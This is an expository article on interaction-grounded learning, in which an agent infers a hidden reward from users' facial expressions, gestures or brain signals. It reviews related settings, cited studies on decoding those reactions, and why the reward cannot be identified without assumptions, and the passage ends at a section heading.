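# Interaction-grounded learning: inferring a latent reward from a user's behaviour

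## Learning from reactions instead of rewards

Interaction-grounded learning is a problem setting in machine learning. A program, called the agent, acts, observes how a person reacts, and has to improve from the reactions alone. It receives no score and isn't told what any reaction means, so it has to learn which reactions follow good actions and, at the same time, which actions produce those reactions. Tengyang Xie, John Langford, Paul Mineiro and Ida Momennejad proposed the setting under this name in 2021.

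Most methods for learning by trial and error need somebody to turn every outcome into a number. In an invited talk, *Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, Mineiro (2023) said this need limits the use of an otherwise very practical family of methods. Reactions are easier to obtain. In *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) list thumbs-up clicks, short review comments, recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and follow-up questions that show whether a search assistant's answer satisfied the user.

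### A device that guesses a number

In *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022) simulated a device that guesses which digit a person is imagining. In each round, the person imagines 7, 8 or 9, and a scanner records activity in a patch of the parietal cortex, a brain region involved in processing numbers. The device uses this recording to pick a digit, which it shows on a screen. The person judges whether it matches the imagined one, and the scanner records the same patch again. The person never presses a "yes" or "no" button, and the device starts without any labelled recordings.

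The recording of the imagined digit is the **context**, x, which the agent observes before it acts. The digit on the screen is the **action**, a. There are three digits to choose from, so the number of actions, K, is 3. The recording of the person's response is the **feedback vector**, y. In this simulation, y holds 64 numbers, one for each small cube of tissue in the patch. The **latent reward**, r, is 1 if the digits match and 0 if they do not. It is called "latent" because it affects what the scanner picks up but never appears in the agent's data.

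A **policy**, π, is a rule for choosing actions from contexts, and its **value**, V(π), is the average latent reward it earns. If the person imagines each digit equally often, a policy that guesses at random has a value of 1/3, as does one that always shows 7. A policy that reads the first recording perfectly has a value of 1.

The device also needs a way to interpret the second recording. A **reward decoder**, ψ, is a learned function that takes in feedback and returns an estimate of the latent reward, a number between 0 and 1. With a good decoder, the device could add an estimated reward to each guess in its records and then use ordinary methods. But it has to learn the decoder from the same records, which contain no rewards to check it against.

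### The protocol

As Xie and colleagues restate the 2021 setting, each round has four steps:

1. The environment draws a context x from a fixed distribution, independently of earlier rounds, and the agent observes it.
2. The agent chooses one of its K actions.
3. The environment generates a latent reward r, which is 0 or 1, and a feedback vector y. Both may depend on the context and the action.
4. The agent observes y. It does not observe r.

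After n rounds, the agent has n triples (x, a, y). The contexts x and feedback vectors y can be arbitrarily rich, such as images, brain recordings or text. The goal is to find the policy π in a class of candidates that has the highest value V(π). This value is the expected latent reward when contexts come from the fixed distribution and actions come from π.

So the agent's success depends on a reward r that it cannot compute, even afterwards. Whoever evaluates the agent has to get r from somewhere else, which is easy in a simulation because the programmer knows which digit the simulated person imagined. With real people, the evaluator usually has to ask them.

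There are two common ways to keep score. In the batch version, which Xie and colleagues mainly study, a fixed policy (often uniformly random choice) collects all the data, the algorithm then outputs one policy, and the score is the gap between that policy's value and the best value available. In the online version the agent learns while it serves the user, and its early mistakes count. There the measure is **regret**, the total reward lost over all rounds against the best policy π*:

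Regret = T · V(π*) − [V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(π_T)]

Here T is the number of rounds and π_t is the policy used in round t. If the number-guessing device guesses at random for all 300 rounds, it gets 100 matches on average. The perfect policy gets 300, so the device's regret is 200. If it guesses at random for the first 60 rounds and perfectly for the rest, its regret is 40. Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than T, because the average regret per round then shrinks towards zero.

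### The same round with more information and with less

Suppose the person imagines 8 and the device shows 7. How much the learner finds out depends on the setting.

| Setting | What the learner receives | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | The correct label, 8, and with it the reward of every digit: 0 for 7, 1 for 8, 0 for 9 | Nothing about this round |
| Contextual bandit | The reward of the digit it showed: 0 | Whether 8 or 9 would have earned the reward |
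| Interaction-grounded learning | 64 numbers | The reward of every digit, including the one it showed |

A contextual bandit is a one-step learning problem named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". In their university lecture *Contextual Bandits & a Real-world RL Case Study*, Janson and Kakade (2023) describe it in three steps: the learner sees a context, pulls an arm (that is, picks an action), and observes a reward for that arm. Interaction-grounded learning changes only the last step, so that the learner observes a reaction instead of a reward. This makes learning harder. A bandit learner already has to try actions that look poor, since it learns nothing about an action it never takes. The interaction-grounded learner has to do the same without knowing how any of its trials turned out.

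The settings differ only in what the learner sees, so researchers can build test problems by hiding information from it. Xie and colleagues took more than 200 supervised classification datasets, treated the predicted class as the action and its correctness as the latent reward, and withheld the labels. A contextual bandit that sees the reward gives them an upper benchmark, since it doesn't have to infer the reward.

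### Judging a policy from another policy's records

Interaction-grounded learning has to estimate how well a new policy would have done from data collected under an old one, and those data record an outcome only for the action that was chosen. Bandit researchers solved the same problem with **importance weighting**, which interaction-grounded learning also uses.

Suppose the rewards are visible and the number-guessing device meets only two kinds of context, A and B, equally often. The person is thinking of 8 in 80% of rounds in A and 20% of rounds in B. The old policy showed 8 with probability 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. The true average reward for always showing 8 would have been 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

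Suppose there are 200 recorded rounds, 100 of kind A and 100 of kind B. In A, the old policy showed 8 in 80 rounds and was right in 64 of them. In B, it showed 8 in 20 rounds and was right in 4. Averaging over all the rounds that showed an 8 gives an estimate of 68/100 = 0.68, which is far too high because the old policy mostly showed 8 when 8 was likely to be right.

Importance weighting divides each reward by the probability with which the old policy chose the action. Every match in A counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and every match in B counts 1/0.2 = 5 times. The total is 64 × 1.25 + 4 × 5 = 100, and 100 divided by 200 rounds gives 0.5, the correct value. In general, with μ for the old policy,

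estimated V(π) = average over all rounds of [π(a | x) / μ(a | x)] · r

where π(a | x) is the probability that π chooses action a in context x. Rare actions get large weights, so a handful of lucky rounds can throw the estimate off. In the example, four matches supply a fifth of the total. And if the old policy never took some action, no weight can make up for the missing data. Uniformly random data collection avoids the worst of this, which is one reason why it turns up so often in this literature.

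In interaction-grounded learning, the reward r in the formula is not observed, so the algorithm substitutes a decoded reward. The decoder's errors carry over into the estimate, and a decoder that swaps matches and mismatches reverses the ranking of policies.

### Several steps, and the missing number

Standard reinforcement learning adds **states** to the bandit problem. An action may earn a reward, and it also moves the agent to a new state, where it takes its next action. For example, a chatbot gets no immediate reward for asking a clarifying question, but the question may lead to a state where it can give a good answer. The agent therefore has to plan for delayed rewards and work out which earlier actions led to them.

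Standard algorithms do this with update rules that take the reward as an input. Q-learning, a textbook method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it makes the correction

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where s′ is the next state, α is a small step size and γ discounts later rewards. Say the estimate stands at 0.5, the step size is 0.1 and the episode ends here, so that the term for the future drops out. A reward of 1 moves the estimate up to 0.55. A reward of 0 moves it down to 0.45. Without r the rule cannot even say in which direction to move. Entering 0 for the missing reward does not help, since every estimate then sinks to zero and all actions look equally worthless. Entering the feedback vector makes no sense, because 64 numbers have no "more" or "less" until something turns them into one. Methods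 that adjust the policy directly have the same gap, since they strengthen each action in proportion to the reward that followed. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) draws the line in the same place: traditional bandit and reinforcement learning problems assume access to the reward, and interaction-grounded learning does not.

According to Zhang and colleagues, all earlier work on interaction-grounded learning was limited to a single step. Their version has H steps per episode. The agent sees a context, passes through H states, and receives one feedback vector at the end. The latent reward depends on the context, the last state and the last action. Value and regret are defined as above, with episodes in place of rounds.

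Before any decoding, the agent has to learn how to reach the various final states. Zhang and colleagues train it to do this with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm and a made-up reward of 1 for arriving in the target state and 0 otherwise. This works because the agent can observe whether it has arrived. The obstacle to learning from users in the same way is that the agent can't directly observe whether they are satisfied.

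### Neighbouring settings

Several other fields also study learners that cannot observe the reward directly. They differ in what the learner observes and, above all, in who determines what the signal means.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* starts from recordings of somebody performing the task. The learner observes the states the demonstrator met and the choices they made, and looks for a reward function that explains those choices. To interpret them, the designer assumes that the demonstrator pursued the reward with reasonable skill. In interaction-grounded learning, the agent acts and the user responds. The user demonstrates nothing, so the method suits tasks that nobody can demonstrate, such as guessing the number in a person's head.

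In *learning from preference comparisons*, a common way to train chatbots, a person looks at two outputs and marks the better one. The score behind the choice stays hidden, but the interface defines the mark's meaning in advance, so a click on the left answer means that answer is better. By contrast, when a user reads a chatbot's reply and types "hm, ok", no interface has defined that response as praise or complaint. Researchers also study comparisons as a dueling bandit problem, in which the learner picks two actions and finds out which one won. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) treats this problem as a case of partial monitoring.

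Of the related problems, *partial monitoring* looks most like interaction-grounded learning at first sight. The learner picks an action, the environment picks an outcome, and the learner receives a symbol but sees neither the outcome nor its own loss (a reward with the sign reversed). Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games*, illustrate this with an orchard that sells apples, some of them rotten. Selling a rotten apple incurs a loss of 1. Tasting a healthy one also incurs a loss of 1, since nobody will buy it afterwards. The seller learns an apple's condition only by tasting it.

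The orchard can solve its problem because it starts with two tables, one giving the loss for each pair of action and outcome and the other giving the symbol. It can therefore convert symbols into losses. If the apple tastes rotten, the loss from selling would have been 1 higher than the loss from tasting, and if it tastes healthy, 1 lower. The general theory rests on conversions of this kind. A game is "globally observable" if, for any two actions, some function of the symbols adds up to the difference between their losses. Without the labels "rotten" and "healthy", the orchard would know only that tasted apples come in two flavours, and it could not convert those flavours into losses. The interaction-grounded learner is in roughly this position.

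Current work keeps the two tables. Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation*, add contexts and apply the theory to a service that answers each question with either a cheap language model or an expensive one. Serving the cheap answer reveals nothing about its quality, while calling the expensive model reveals whether the two agree. The service still knows in advance what agreement means and how heavily to penalise a wrong answer. The tables also determine how hard a game is. Antos and colleagues show that, apart from certain degenerate cases, the best achievable regret in games with two outcomes is zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T, and they call the last class "hopeless". An interaction-grounded learner has no tables from which to work out how hard its problem is.

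In *latent bandits*, the learner observes the reward after every action, but something else is hidden. In *Latent Bandits Revisited* (Hong, Kveton and colleagues, 2020), it is the user's type, such as one of a few clusters of people with similar tastes. The learner also has a model, fitted to past data, of how much each type likes each item. One of the paper's algorithms keeps a list of possible types and removes a type when the rewards predicted for it exceed the observed rewards by too much, a test that requires observing the reward. *Latent Order Bandits* (2026) requires the learner to know only the order in which each type ranks the actions, rather than the average reward of every action, but the learner still observes the reward.

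The *language game* in *Learning Language Games through Interaction* (Wang, Liang and Manning, 2016) does begin with signals of unknown meaning, because the computer starts with no knowledge of the player's language. The player wants to rearrange coloured blocks but can only type instructions, and the computer moves the blocks. One hundred people played, and they could use English, Polish or a code of their own. After each instruction, the computer offered a ranked list of possible results, and the player scrolled to the intended one and clicked it. The computer already knew what a click meant, so it could learn from each one what the instruction was for. The game would be interaction-grounded learning if the player only reacted to the result, for example by sighing at a wrong arrangement, and the computer had to work out what the reaction meant.

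### Conditional independence

Without a table, labels or an agreed click, the learner needs another way to connect the feedback to the reward. Interaction-grounded learning methods almost always rely on an assumption of **conditional independence**, which means that, given the latent reward, the action, the context or both provide no further information about the feedback.

An invented example with smiles shows what the assumption does. A user smiles after 80% of correct guesses and after 10% of wrong ones, whatever the digit. The device is right in 30% of the rounds in which it shows 7 and in 60% of those in which it shows 8. The smile rates are then

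- after a 7: 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31
- after an 8: 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52

Action and smile are dependent, since an 8 draws more smiles. But they are independent once the reward is known: the smile rate is 80% for both digits when the guess is correct and 10% for both when it is wrong. The difference in smile rates between the two actions, 0.21, is therefore the difference in their accuracy, 0.3, times the 0.7 by which a correct guess raises the smile rate. So if two actions draw different reactions, they must earn different rewards. The learner can use this without ever seeing a reward, although it cannot tell from the smile rates alone whether a smile means a high reward.

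Now suppose the user finds the digit 8 funny, and smiles after 90% of correct 8s and 50% of wrong ones. Suppose also that the device is right only 10% of the time when it shows an 8. The smile rate after an 8 is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54, well above the 0.31 for a 7. A learner that relies on the assumption will rate 8 as the better guess, even though it is right only a third as often as 7.

The decoder's inputs also depend on how much independence one can assume. The 2021 paper assumed that the feedback doesn't depend on the context or action once the reward is known, so its decoder, ψ(y), needs only the feedback. The number-guessing device breaks this assumption, because the brain signal of a user who has just seen an 8 carries traces of the 8 as well as of the verdict. Xie and colleagues let the feedback depend on the action too, and use a decoder ψ(y, a). If users react differently,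 so that one smiles where another grimaces, the decoder ψ(x, y) also needs the context, which includes who the user is. Zhang and colleagues work with a version of this, in which the feedback may depend on the context and the final state but, once these and the reward are fixed, not on the action.

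## Facial expressions, gestures and brain signals as feedback

Whether conditional independence holds depends on how people react. People frown, nod, laugh and wave a hand in annoyance, and their brains respond to a mistake within half a second. All of these signals carry some information about what a person thinks of the agent's action, as well as information about other things.

Most measurements of these signals come from research that uses labels. Researchers usually work in two stages. They first record people's reactions to events whose reward is already known and train a decoder to predict the reward from the reaction. They then use the decoder's output as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Interaction-grounded learning is meant to work without the first stage.

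### Faces and heads

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, had 17 people, mostly computer science students, watch a bus drive around a grid. The bus earned 6 points for picking up a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. It chose at random which of the three to seek out, so viewers had plenty to react to. Each point was worth a dollar to the viewer. This gave viewers a reason to want a high score, so the researchers could label each reaction with the score that went with it. They told viewers only that their reactions "are being recorded for research purposes", so that nobody would make faces on purpose to teach the machine.

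Frowns tended to follow losses and nods gains, typically about 1.5 seconds after the event. Smiles made up a large share of all gestures but were not strongly associated with either, although several earlier systems had counted a smile as praise. The reactions to losing 1 point and losing 5 also looked similar. Facial reactions therefore gave some indication of whether an outcome was good or bad, which would be enough for a latent reward of 0 or 1, but little indication of how bad it was.

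Timing is another difficulty. Reactions began anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event, because viewers could see a crash coming, to 3.6 seconds after it. If an agent acts several times within that window, a frown could be a response to any of those actions. The protocol of interaction-grounded learning has one feedback vector per action, so it assumes that each reaction has already been matched to the action that caused it.

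To test how much a human could read from the faces, six of the researchers watched the recordings next to a version of the game in which colours hid what the objects were. They then tried to rank the three objects by reward. Their rankings were scored with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for the correct order, −1 for the reverse and 0 on average for guessing. The six averaged 0.21, which means they ordered about 60% of the pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The best scored 0.57, and one did worse than chance.

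The decoder was a neural network. Existing software measured the position of the head and the movements of parts of the face, such as the eyebrows and the corners of the mouth. From a few seconds of these measurements, the network estimated the probability of each of the three rewards. It did not receive the state of the game or the bus's action, so it has the form ψ(y) and relies on the same independence assumption as the 2021 paper. On episodes held back from training, it ranked the objects significantly better than chance. Cui and colleagues also tried to predict other quantities from the faces, such as whether a move was optimal or how much it improved the bus's prospects, but those networks only memorised their training data.

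They then let a bus learn from live reactions. It kept a probability for each possible ranking of the objects, updated these probabilities from the viewer's face, and drove according to the likeliest ranking. In sessions with ten new viewers, the bus did better than a random policy in nine, and in seven the likeliest ranking at the end was one that leads to optimal driving. The test was informal because the pandemic led the researchers to recruit friends and test them at home. They also did not pay the viewers, which removed the main reason to care about the score.

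The researchers also applied the decoder to a robot arm sorting cans into a recycling bin. Its scores, averaged over up to 14 viewers, ranked eight recorded arm movements with a τ of 0.70. This is good evidence that some of what the network had learned was not specific to the bus game. But all the viewers had also supplied training data, and a robot in somebody's kitchen would have to rely on the face of one new person.

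### Reactions outside the laboratory

The bus viewers sat alone in a room with nothing else to look at. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Signal or 'Noise'*, instead put a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks and programmed it to make occasional mistakes, such as brewing without a cup. They recorded 39 visits by 49 people. The visitors reacted to mistakes with their faces, voices and bodies, but they also reacted to each other, to their phones and to passers-by. They laughed at 35% of the robot's errors, and in 33% of the visits they laughed when no error was under way. These percentages can't be compared directly, because one is a share of errors and the other a share of visits, but they show that a decoder can't treat laughter as a sign of a mistake. Groups produced more signals than single visitors, both relevant and irrelevant.

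A decoder for such a place would first have to work out whether a reaction is about the robot. People can help by putting their reactions into words. Some visitors did say what had gone wrong without being asked, but often to their friends rather than to the robot.

*Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes* (2025) reviews several detectors of this kind, including one that recognised a robot's technical failures from head and shoulder movements alone. It reports that none of the studies it reviews asked the users themselves what their reactions meant. Outside observers labelled the recordings instead. A decoder trained on such labels learns to predict how an observer would interpret the user's face, so even a decoder with high measured accuracy can be wrong about what a reaction meant when the observer and the user disagree.

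Hand gestures range from deliberate messages to involuntary movements. A thumbs-up is nearly equivalent to a button press, since the person means it as a message and its meaning is conventional. A hand thrown up in frustration is more like a frown. Hands are harder to read than faces because people also use them for the task. Someone reaching towards a robot may be complaining, trying to help or picking up the coffee. Cui and colleagues count hand gestures as implicit feedback, but they recorded only faces and heads and left gestures and gaze to later work.

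### The brain's response to an error

An electroencephalogram (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It tracks changes from one millisecond to the next but shows only roughly where in the brain they arise. When a person makes or notices an error, the recording shows an **error-related potential**. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) describes this as a dip in voltage between 80 and 300 milliseconds after the event and a peak between 200 and 500 milliseconds. The signal appears much sooner than a frown, and the person doesn't have to do anything to produce it.

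But the textbook curve is an average of many trials, 185 from one person in an example that Poole and Lee give. An agent that learns from each action has to decode a single trial, in which other brain activity, blinks and muscle movements overlap with the response. One overlapping signal is a positive peak about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus. Rare events elicit this peak, and researchers associate it with surprise and attention. If errors are rare in the training data, a decoder may partly learn to detect surprise, and it could then treat an unexpectedly good action as an error.

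In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), twelve people watched an agent move through a maze and pressed a button when it went against an arrow on the screen. In some conditions, a tone or vibration also marked the move as right or wrong, either agreeing with the arrow or contradicting it. Each person completed 720 trials and had a separate brain-signal decoder. The best decoder reached 82% accuracy with the arrow alone. With a tone added, it reached 88% when the tone agreed with the arrow and 82% when it did not.

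These accuracies probably overstate how well a decoder can detect errors from EEG. Liu and colleagues cut out the stretch of EEG around the button press for trials with a reported error, and around the agent's arrival at the junction for all other trials. The decoder could therefore tell the two kinds of trial apart partly by the brain activity of pressing the button. In actual use there would be no button press, and nothing to show which stretch to cut out.

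### Learning games from brain signals

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback*, Xu, Agarwal and colleagues (2020) tested whether such a signal is good enough to learn from. Five people wore electrode caps and watched an agent play three simple games, in which it moved a cursor to a target, caught a falling egg or found its way through a maze. The agent made a move every 1.5 seconds.

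The researchers measured the decoder by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong move a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC averaged 0.89 for the maze, 0.83 for the egg and 0.77 for the cursor. Accuracy varied a good deal between people. Among the twelve people listed in one table, the decoder recognised 80% of wrong moves and 85% of correct ones for one person, but only 60% and 56% for another.

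The simplest way to use the decoder is to subtract a penalty whenever it detects an error, which requires a person to watch the agent's entire training. Xu and colleagues found a cheaper way. Each person watched 20 runs through the maze before training began. From the decoded judgements, the program estimated which moves the person would favour in each position, treating the judgements as noisy, and turned this estimate into an extra reward. During training, the agent received

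total reward = reward from the game + 3 · exp(−n/80) · extra reward

where n is the number of episodes played so far. The extra reward has a weight of 3 at the start, 1.1 after 80 episodes and about 0.25 after 200, so that decoding errors matter less as the agent gains experience of its own. The agent learned the maze 2.25 times as fast as without the brain signals. It needed about 500 judgements per person, compared with about 2,070 when somebody watched the entire training.

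The agent in this experiment always knew whether it had reached the exit. The brain signals sped up learning from this visible reward but did not replace it, so the problem was considerably easier than interaction-grounded learning.

Xu and colleagues also argue that brain signals work better than button presses. They asked online workers to press a key to mark each move of a maze agent as right or wrong. The workers caught 53% of the wrong moves when the agent moved every 1.5 seconds, and only 22% when it moved twice a second. These were different people from those who wore the caps, and they worked unsupervised, but the rates were this low even after the researchers dropped everybody who marked fewer than half of the moves. The comparison is weak evidence about a motivated user with time to answer, but it is reasonable to conclude from it that keys are of little use when an agent acts twice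 a second.

### How far a poor decoder can take a learner

In Xu and colleagues' table, the decoder correctly identifies on average 73% of wrong moves and 70% of correct ones. If the agent makes 20 wrong moves out of 100, the decoder flags about 15 of them as errors, but it also flags 24 of the 80 correct moves, so most of its flags are false. If the agent improves until only 5 moves in 100 are wrong, nearly nine out of ten flags are false.

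Such a decoder can still rank actions, as the smile rates could. It labels 70% of correct moves and 27% of wrong ones as correct. If one action is right 30% of the time and another 60%, the gap between their average rewards shrinks from 0.30 with the true reward to 0.13 with the decoder. The learner needs about six times as many rounds to detect the smaller gap.

This calculation assumes conditional independence, meaning that the decoder makes the same mistakes whatever the action. Xu and colleagues found a small departure from this. The decoder recognised 77% of errors in which the agent moved to a wrong square, but 72% of those in which it wrongly stayed where it was. A learner would therefore rate useless waiting slightly above useless moving, and more data would only reinforce this bias. A difference larger than these five percentage points could reverse a ranking, as in the example of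 the user who finds the digit 8 funny.

### Robot arms and recorded brains

Two 2025 studies from Korea University give the learner the decoder's probability instead of a yes-or-no answer, so an uncertain reading counts for less. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, simulated a robot arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past obstacles. If the decoded probability of an error is p, the arm receives 1 − p as feedback. The program adds this to a "sparse" reward, which the arm earns only for completing the task, with penalties for collisions. For comparison, other arms learned from the sparse reward alone, or from a "dense" hand-built reward that also scored how closely they followed an ideal path.

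Late in training, the arm with the brain signals succeeded in 39% of attempts and the arm with the dense reward in 54%. The arm with the sparse reward never succeeded. Kim and colleagues call the first two results comparable, but the spread between runs was about 40 percentage points for both, so the data show neither a clear difference nor that the two are equal.

The brain signals came from a public collection of recordings of twelve people who had watched a different robot some years earlier. The program replayed these recordings while the simulated arm moved, with nobody watching it. A replayed recording carries information about the arm's current movement only if somebody selects it to match, for instance by playing an "error" recording after a bad movement. Kim and colleagues do not explain how they matched the two. If they chose recordings using a rule that already specified which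 movements were good, then the arm learned from a hand-built reward with realistic noise added. That would be a useful test of how much noise the algorithm tolerates, but it would not show that an arm can learn what a person wants from their brain signals.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same recordings for a similar task and varied the weight of the feedback, α:

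total reward = sparse reward + α · (0.5 − p)

If the decoder is 90% sure of an error and the weight α is 0.3, the arm loses 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The results depended heavily on α.

| Weight of the brain signals | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (sparse reward only) | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 |

With a weight of 0.5, the arm did worse than without any feedback. It also collided least, and Kim and colleagues suggest that strong, noisy feedback had made it too cautious to finish the task. The spreads are again large, between 0.32 and 0.45, so the order of neighbouring rows means little. In the earlier study, the largest weight tried, 0.7, worked best, though with a different formula. Users of the method therefore have to find a good weight for each task, and the obvious way is to measure success, which requires the true reward.

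### What the labels cost

The most obvious drawback of calibration is the time it takes, during which the interface does nothing useful for its user. Liu and colleagues needed 720 trials for each personal decoder. Xu and colleagues recorded each person for up to 15 minutes per game, or at most 600 labelled reactions at one move every 1.5 seconds.

Labels also require a task with a known reward, but a decoder is needed only when the reward is unknown. Researchers therefore calibrate on one task and use the decoder on another. When Xu and colleagues trained on the egg game, where the right move is obvious, and tested on the maze, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.81. When they trained on the cursor game instead, it fell to 0.69. The choice of calibration task therefore matters, and it is hard to evaluate without labels from the target task.

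Calibrating a decoder on other people would spare the user the calibration session. In the first robot-arm study, Kim and colleagues trained each decoder on eleven people and tested it on the twelfth. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, but for some people it was barely above chance. Facial expressions also vary between people, and Cui and colleagues' network mostly failed on the viewers whom the human judges had found hard to read. Their training data came from people aged 18 to 28, and they warn that a decoder may work poorly for groups that are poorly represented in its training data.

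A good personal decoder can go out of date because electrodes never sit in exactly the same place twice and a camera may move between sessions. Cui and colleagues corrected for the camera by subtracting a running average of the head's position, so that only changes counted. *An Augmented Reality Brain-Robot Interface for Generalist Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes an interface that decodes which movement a user imagines, which is an intention rather than a judgement. Its accuracy was 70% on recorded data, and performance varied between sessions. In live use accuracy rose to 86%, because the system combined several readings and let users cancel a wrong one by looking away, a more dependable signal than imagined movement.

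Many people with paralysis, who are among the main intended users of brain interfaces, can't supply labels by pressing a button, as participants did in Liu and colleagues' experiment. Having them watch a game with obvious right and wrong moves avoids this problem, because the labels come from the game. But they still have to understand the game, pay attention and care how it goes. If someone can't follow instructions, or their condition prevents others from checking whether they have understood, there may be no way to obtain trustworthy labels.

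### When a pre-trained decoder is the better choice

Learning without labels has drawbacks too. The number-guessing device guessed at random for its first 60 rounds, and its user lost 40 matches as a result. A calibration session of the same length might be no more tiring, and it would establish from the start which reactions mean "good". It also lets the designer measure the decoder's accuracy before anything depends on it. This is a strong reason to use labels when an early mistake could hurt somebody, as with a robot arm near a person's face.

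Error-related potentials suit pre-training better than most signals because they have a similar shape in different people and tasks. A decoder trained on other people can be good enough to start with, and a short calibration can show whether it fails for a new user. It also helps if the user has a reliable way to object. The robot in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) monitors faces and speech for signs of an error, but users can also tell it directly that something went wrong.

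Labels are hardest to justify when a signal is specific to one person, changes faster than anyone can recalibrate, or comes from someone who can't take part in calibration. A few interfaces already work without labels by learning the user's goal and the meaning of the signals together.

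## Why the reward cannot be recovered without assumptions

Without labelled reactions, a learner has only its records of contexts, actions and feedback. More records do not always help, because users who want opposite things can produce identical records. To tell such users apart, the learner needs an assumption about them that comes from outside the records.

### Feedback that repeats the context and the action

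Xie and colleagues begin with an extreme case, in which the feedback is y = (x, a). For the number-guessing device, this would mean that the second brain recording shows which digit the person imagined and which digit is on the screen, and nothing else. Suppose also that the device can already read the imagined digit from the first recording. The argument has three premises:

1. The feedback repeats the context and the action.
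2. The context and the action fix the reward, with no element of chance.
3. The learner does not know in advance which combinations earn a reward.

Here are the rounds in which the person imagines 8, for three users with different wishes.

| Digit shown | Feedback | Reward if the user wants a match | Reward if the user wants the next digit up | Reward if the user always wants a 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
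| 7 | (8, 7) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | (8, 8) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | (8, 9) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A perfect decoder exists for each of these users. For the one who wants a match, it returns 1 whenever the two digits in the feedback agree. But the learner cannot determine which decoder fits its user, because all three users produce the same feedback. Each of the nine combinations of imagined and shown digit may earn 0 or 1, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible reward functions. The records would be the same under all of them, however long the device runs.

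So no algorithm works for every user. For any policy an algorithm chooses from these records, one of the 512 reward functions gives that policy a reward of 0 in every round and gives some other policy a reward of 1 in every round. Picking a policy at random only spreads the failures over different users.

Real feedback often contains traces of the context and the action, though seldom an exact copy of them. *An Information Theoretic Approach to Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Hu, Farnia and Leung, 2024) distinguishes noise that is unrelated to the context and the action from noise that varies with them. Traffic outside the house makes every reply to a smart speaker harder to hear, whatever the speaker has just done. But if the speaker switches on a fan, the microphone records the fan along with the reply, and a decoder may mistake the sound of the fan for approval.

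### The mirror problem

Now suppose the feedback depends only on the reward, as in the earlier example of the user who smiles mostly after correct guesses.

Suppose a second user is trying to outwit the device and so wants it to guess wrong. This user smiles wryly after 80% of the rounds that go badly for them and after only 10% of those that go well.

| | User who wants a match | User who wants a miss |
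|---|---|---|
| Good outcomes after a 7 | 30% | 70% |
| Good outcomes after an 8 | 60% | 40% |
| Smiles after a good outcome | 80% | 10% |
| Smiles after a bad outcome | 10% | 80% |
| **Smiles after a 7** | **31%** | **31%** |
| **Smiles after an 8** | **52%** | **52%** |
| Better digit to show | 8 | 7 |

The learner sees only the two rows in bold. For the second user, the smile rate after a 7 is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31, the same as for the first. In general, if R is the chance of a good outcome for some context and action, and the user smiles with probability p after a good outcome and q after a bad one, the smile rate is

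R · p + (1 − R) · q

Replacing R with 1 − R and exchanging p and q leaves the sum unchanged. The same holds for any kind of feedback if p and q are the distributions of reactions to each reward. Every environment therefore has a counterpart with the opposite rewards and the same observations, as Xie and colleagues point out in their second example.

Both swaps are necessary to reproduce the records in the table. If the second user also wanted matches, and only the meaning of the smile were reversed, the smile rates would instead be 59% after a 7 and 38% after an 8. The learner could not interpret those records either, because they fit both a user who prefers 8 and smiles at disappointments and one who prefers 7 and smiles at successes.

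Conditional independence does not rule out the mirror image, since both users in the table satisfy it. Even sorting the reactions perfectly into two groups does not rule it out, because if a decoder ψ fits the records, 1 − ψ fits them equally well. A number-guessing device that picked the wrong decoder would learn never to show the imagined digit, so its value would be 0, which is worse than guessing at random.

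Xie and colleagues note that hidden rewards have values, so it matters which is which. In other parts of reinforcement learning, this kind of ambiguity is harmless. An agent that discovers two hidden states can call them A and B or B and A, and its plans are the same.

Jakobson's *Motor Signs for 'Yes' and 'No'* (1972) describes a case in which people faced half of this problem. Russian soldiers in Bulgaria during the war of 1877–78 nodded for "yes" and shook their heads for "no", while the Bulgarians did roughly the reverse. The soldiers could switch to the local code fairly easily. The greater difficulty was that the Bulgarians did not know whether a given Russian had switched, so they could see the movement clearly and still not know the answer. The Bulgarian "no" starts with the head moving back rather than forward, but Jakobson adds that repeated nodding makes this hard to notice.

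The Bulgarians could use other knowledge to work out the code, for example that a soldier who had marched all day probably wanted food. A learner in the full mirror problem has no such knowledge about what its user wants, so it cannot work out the code this way.

### What outside knowledge can settle

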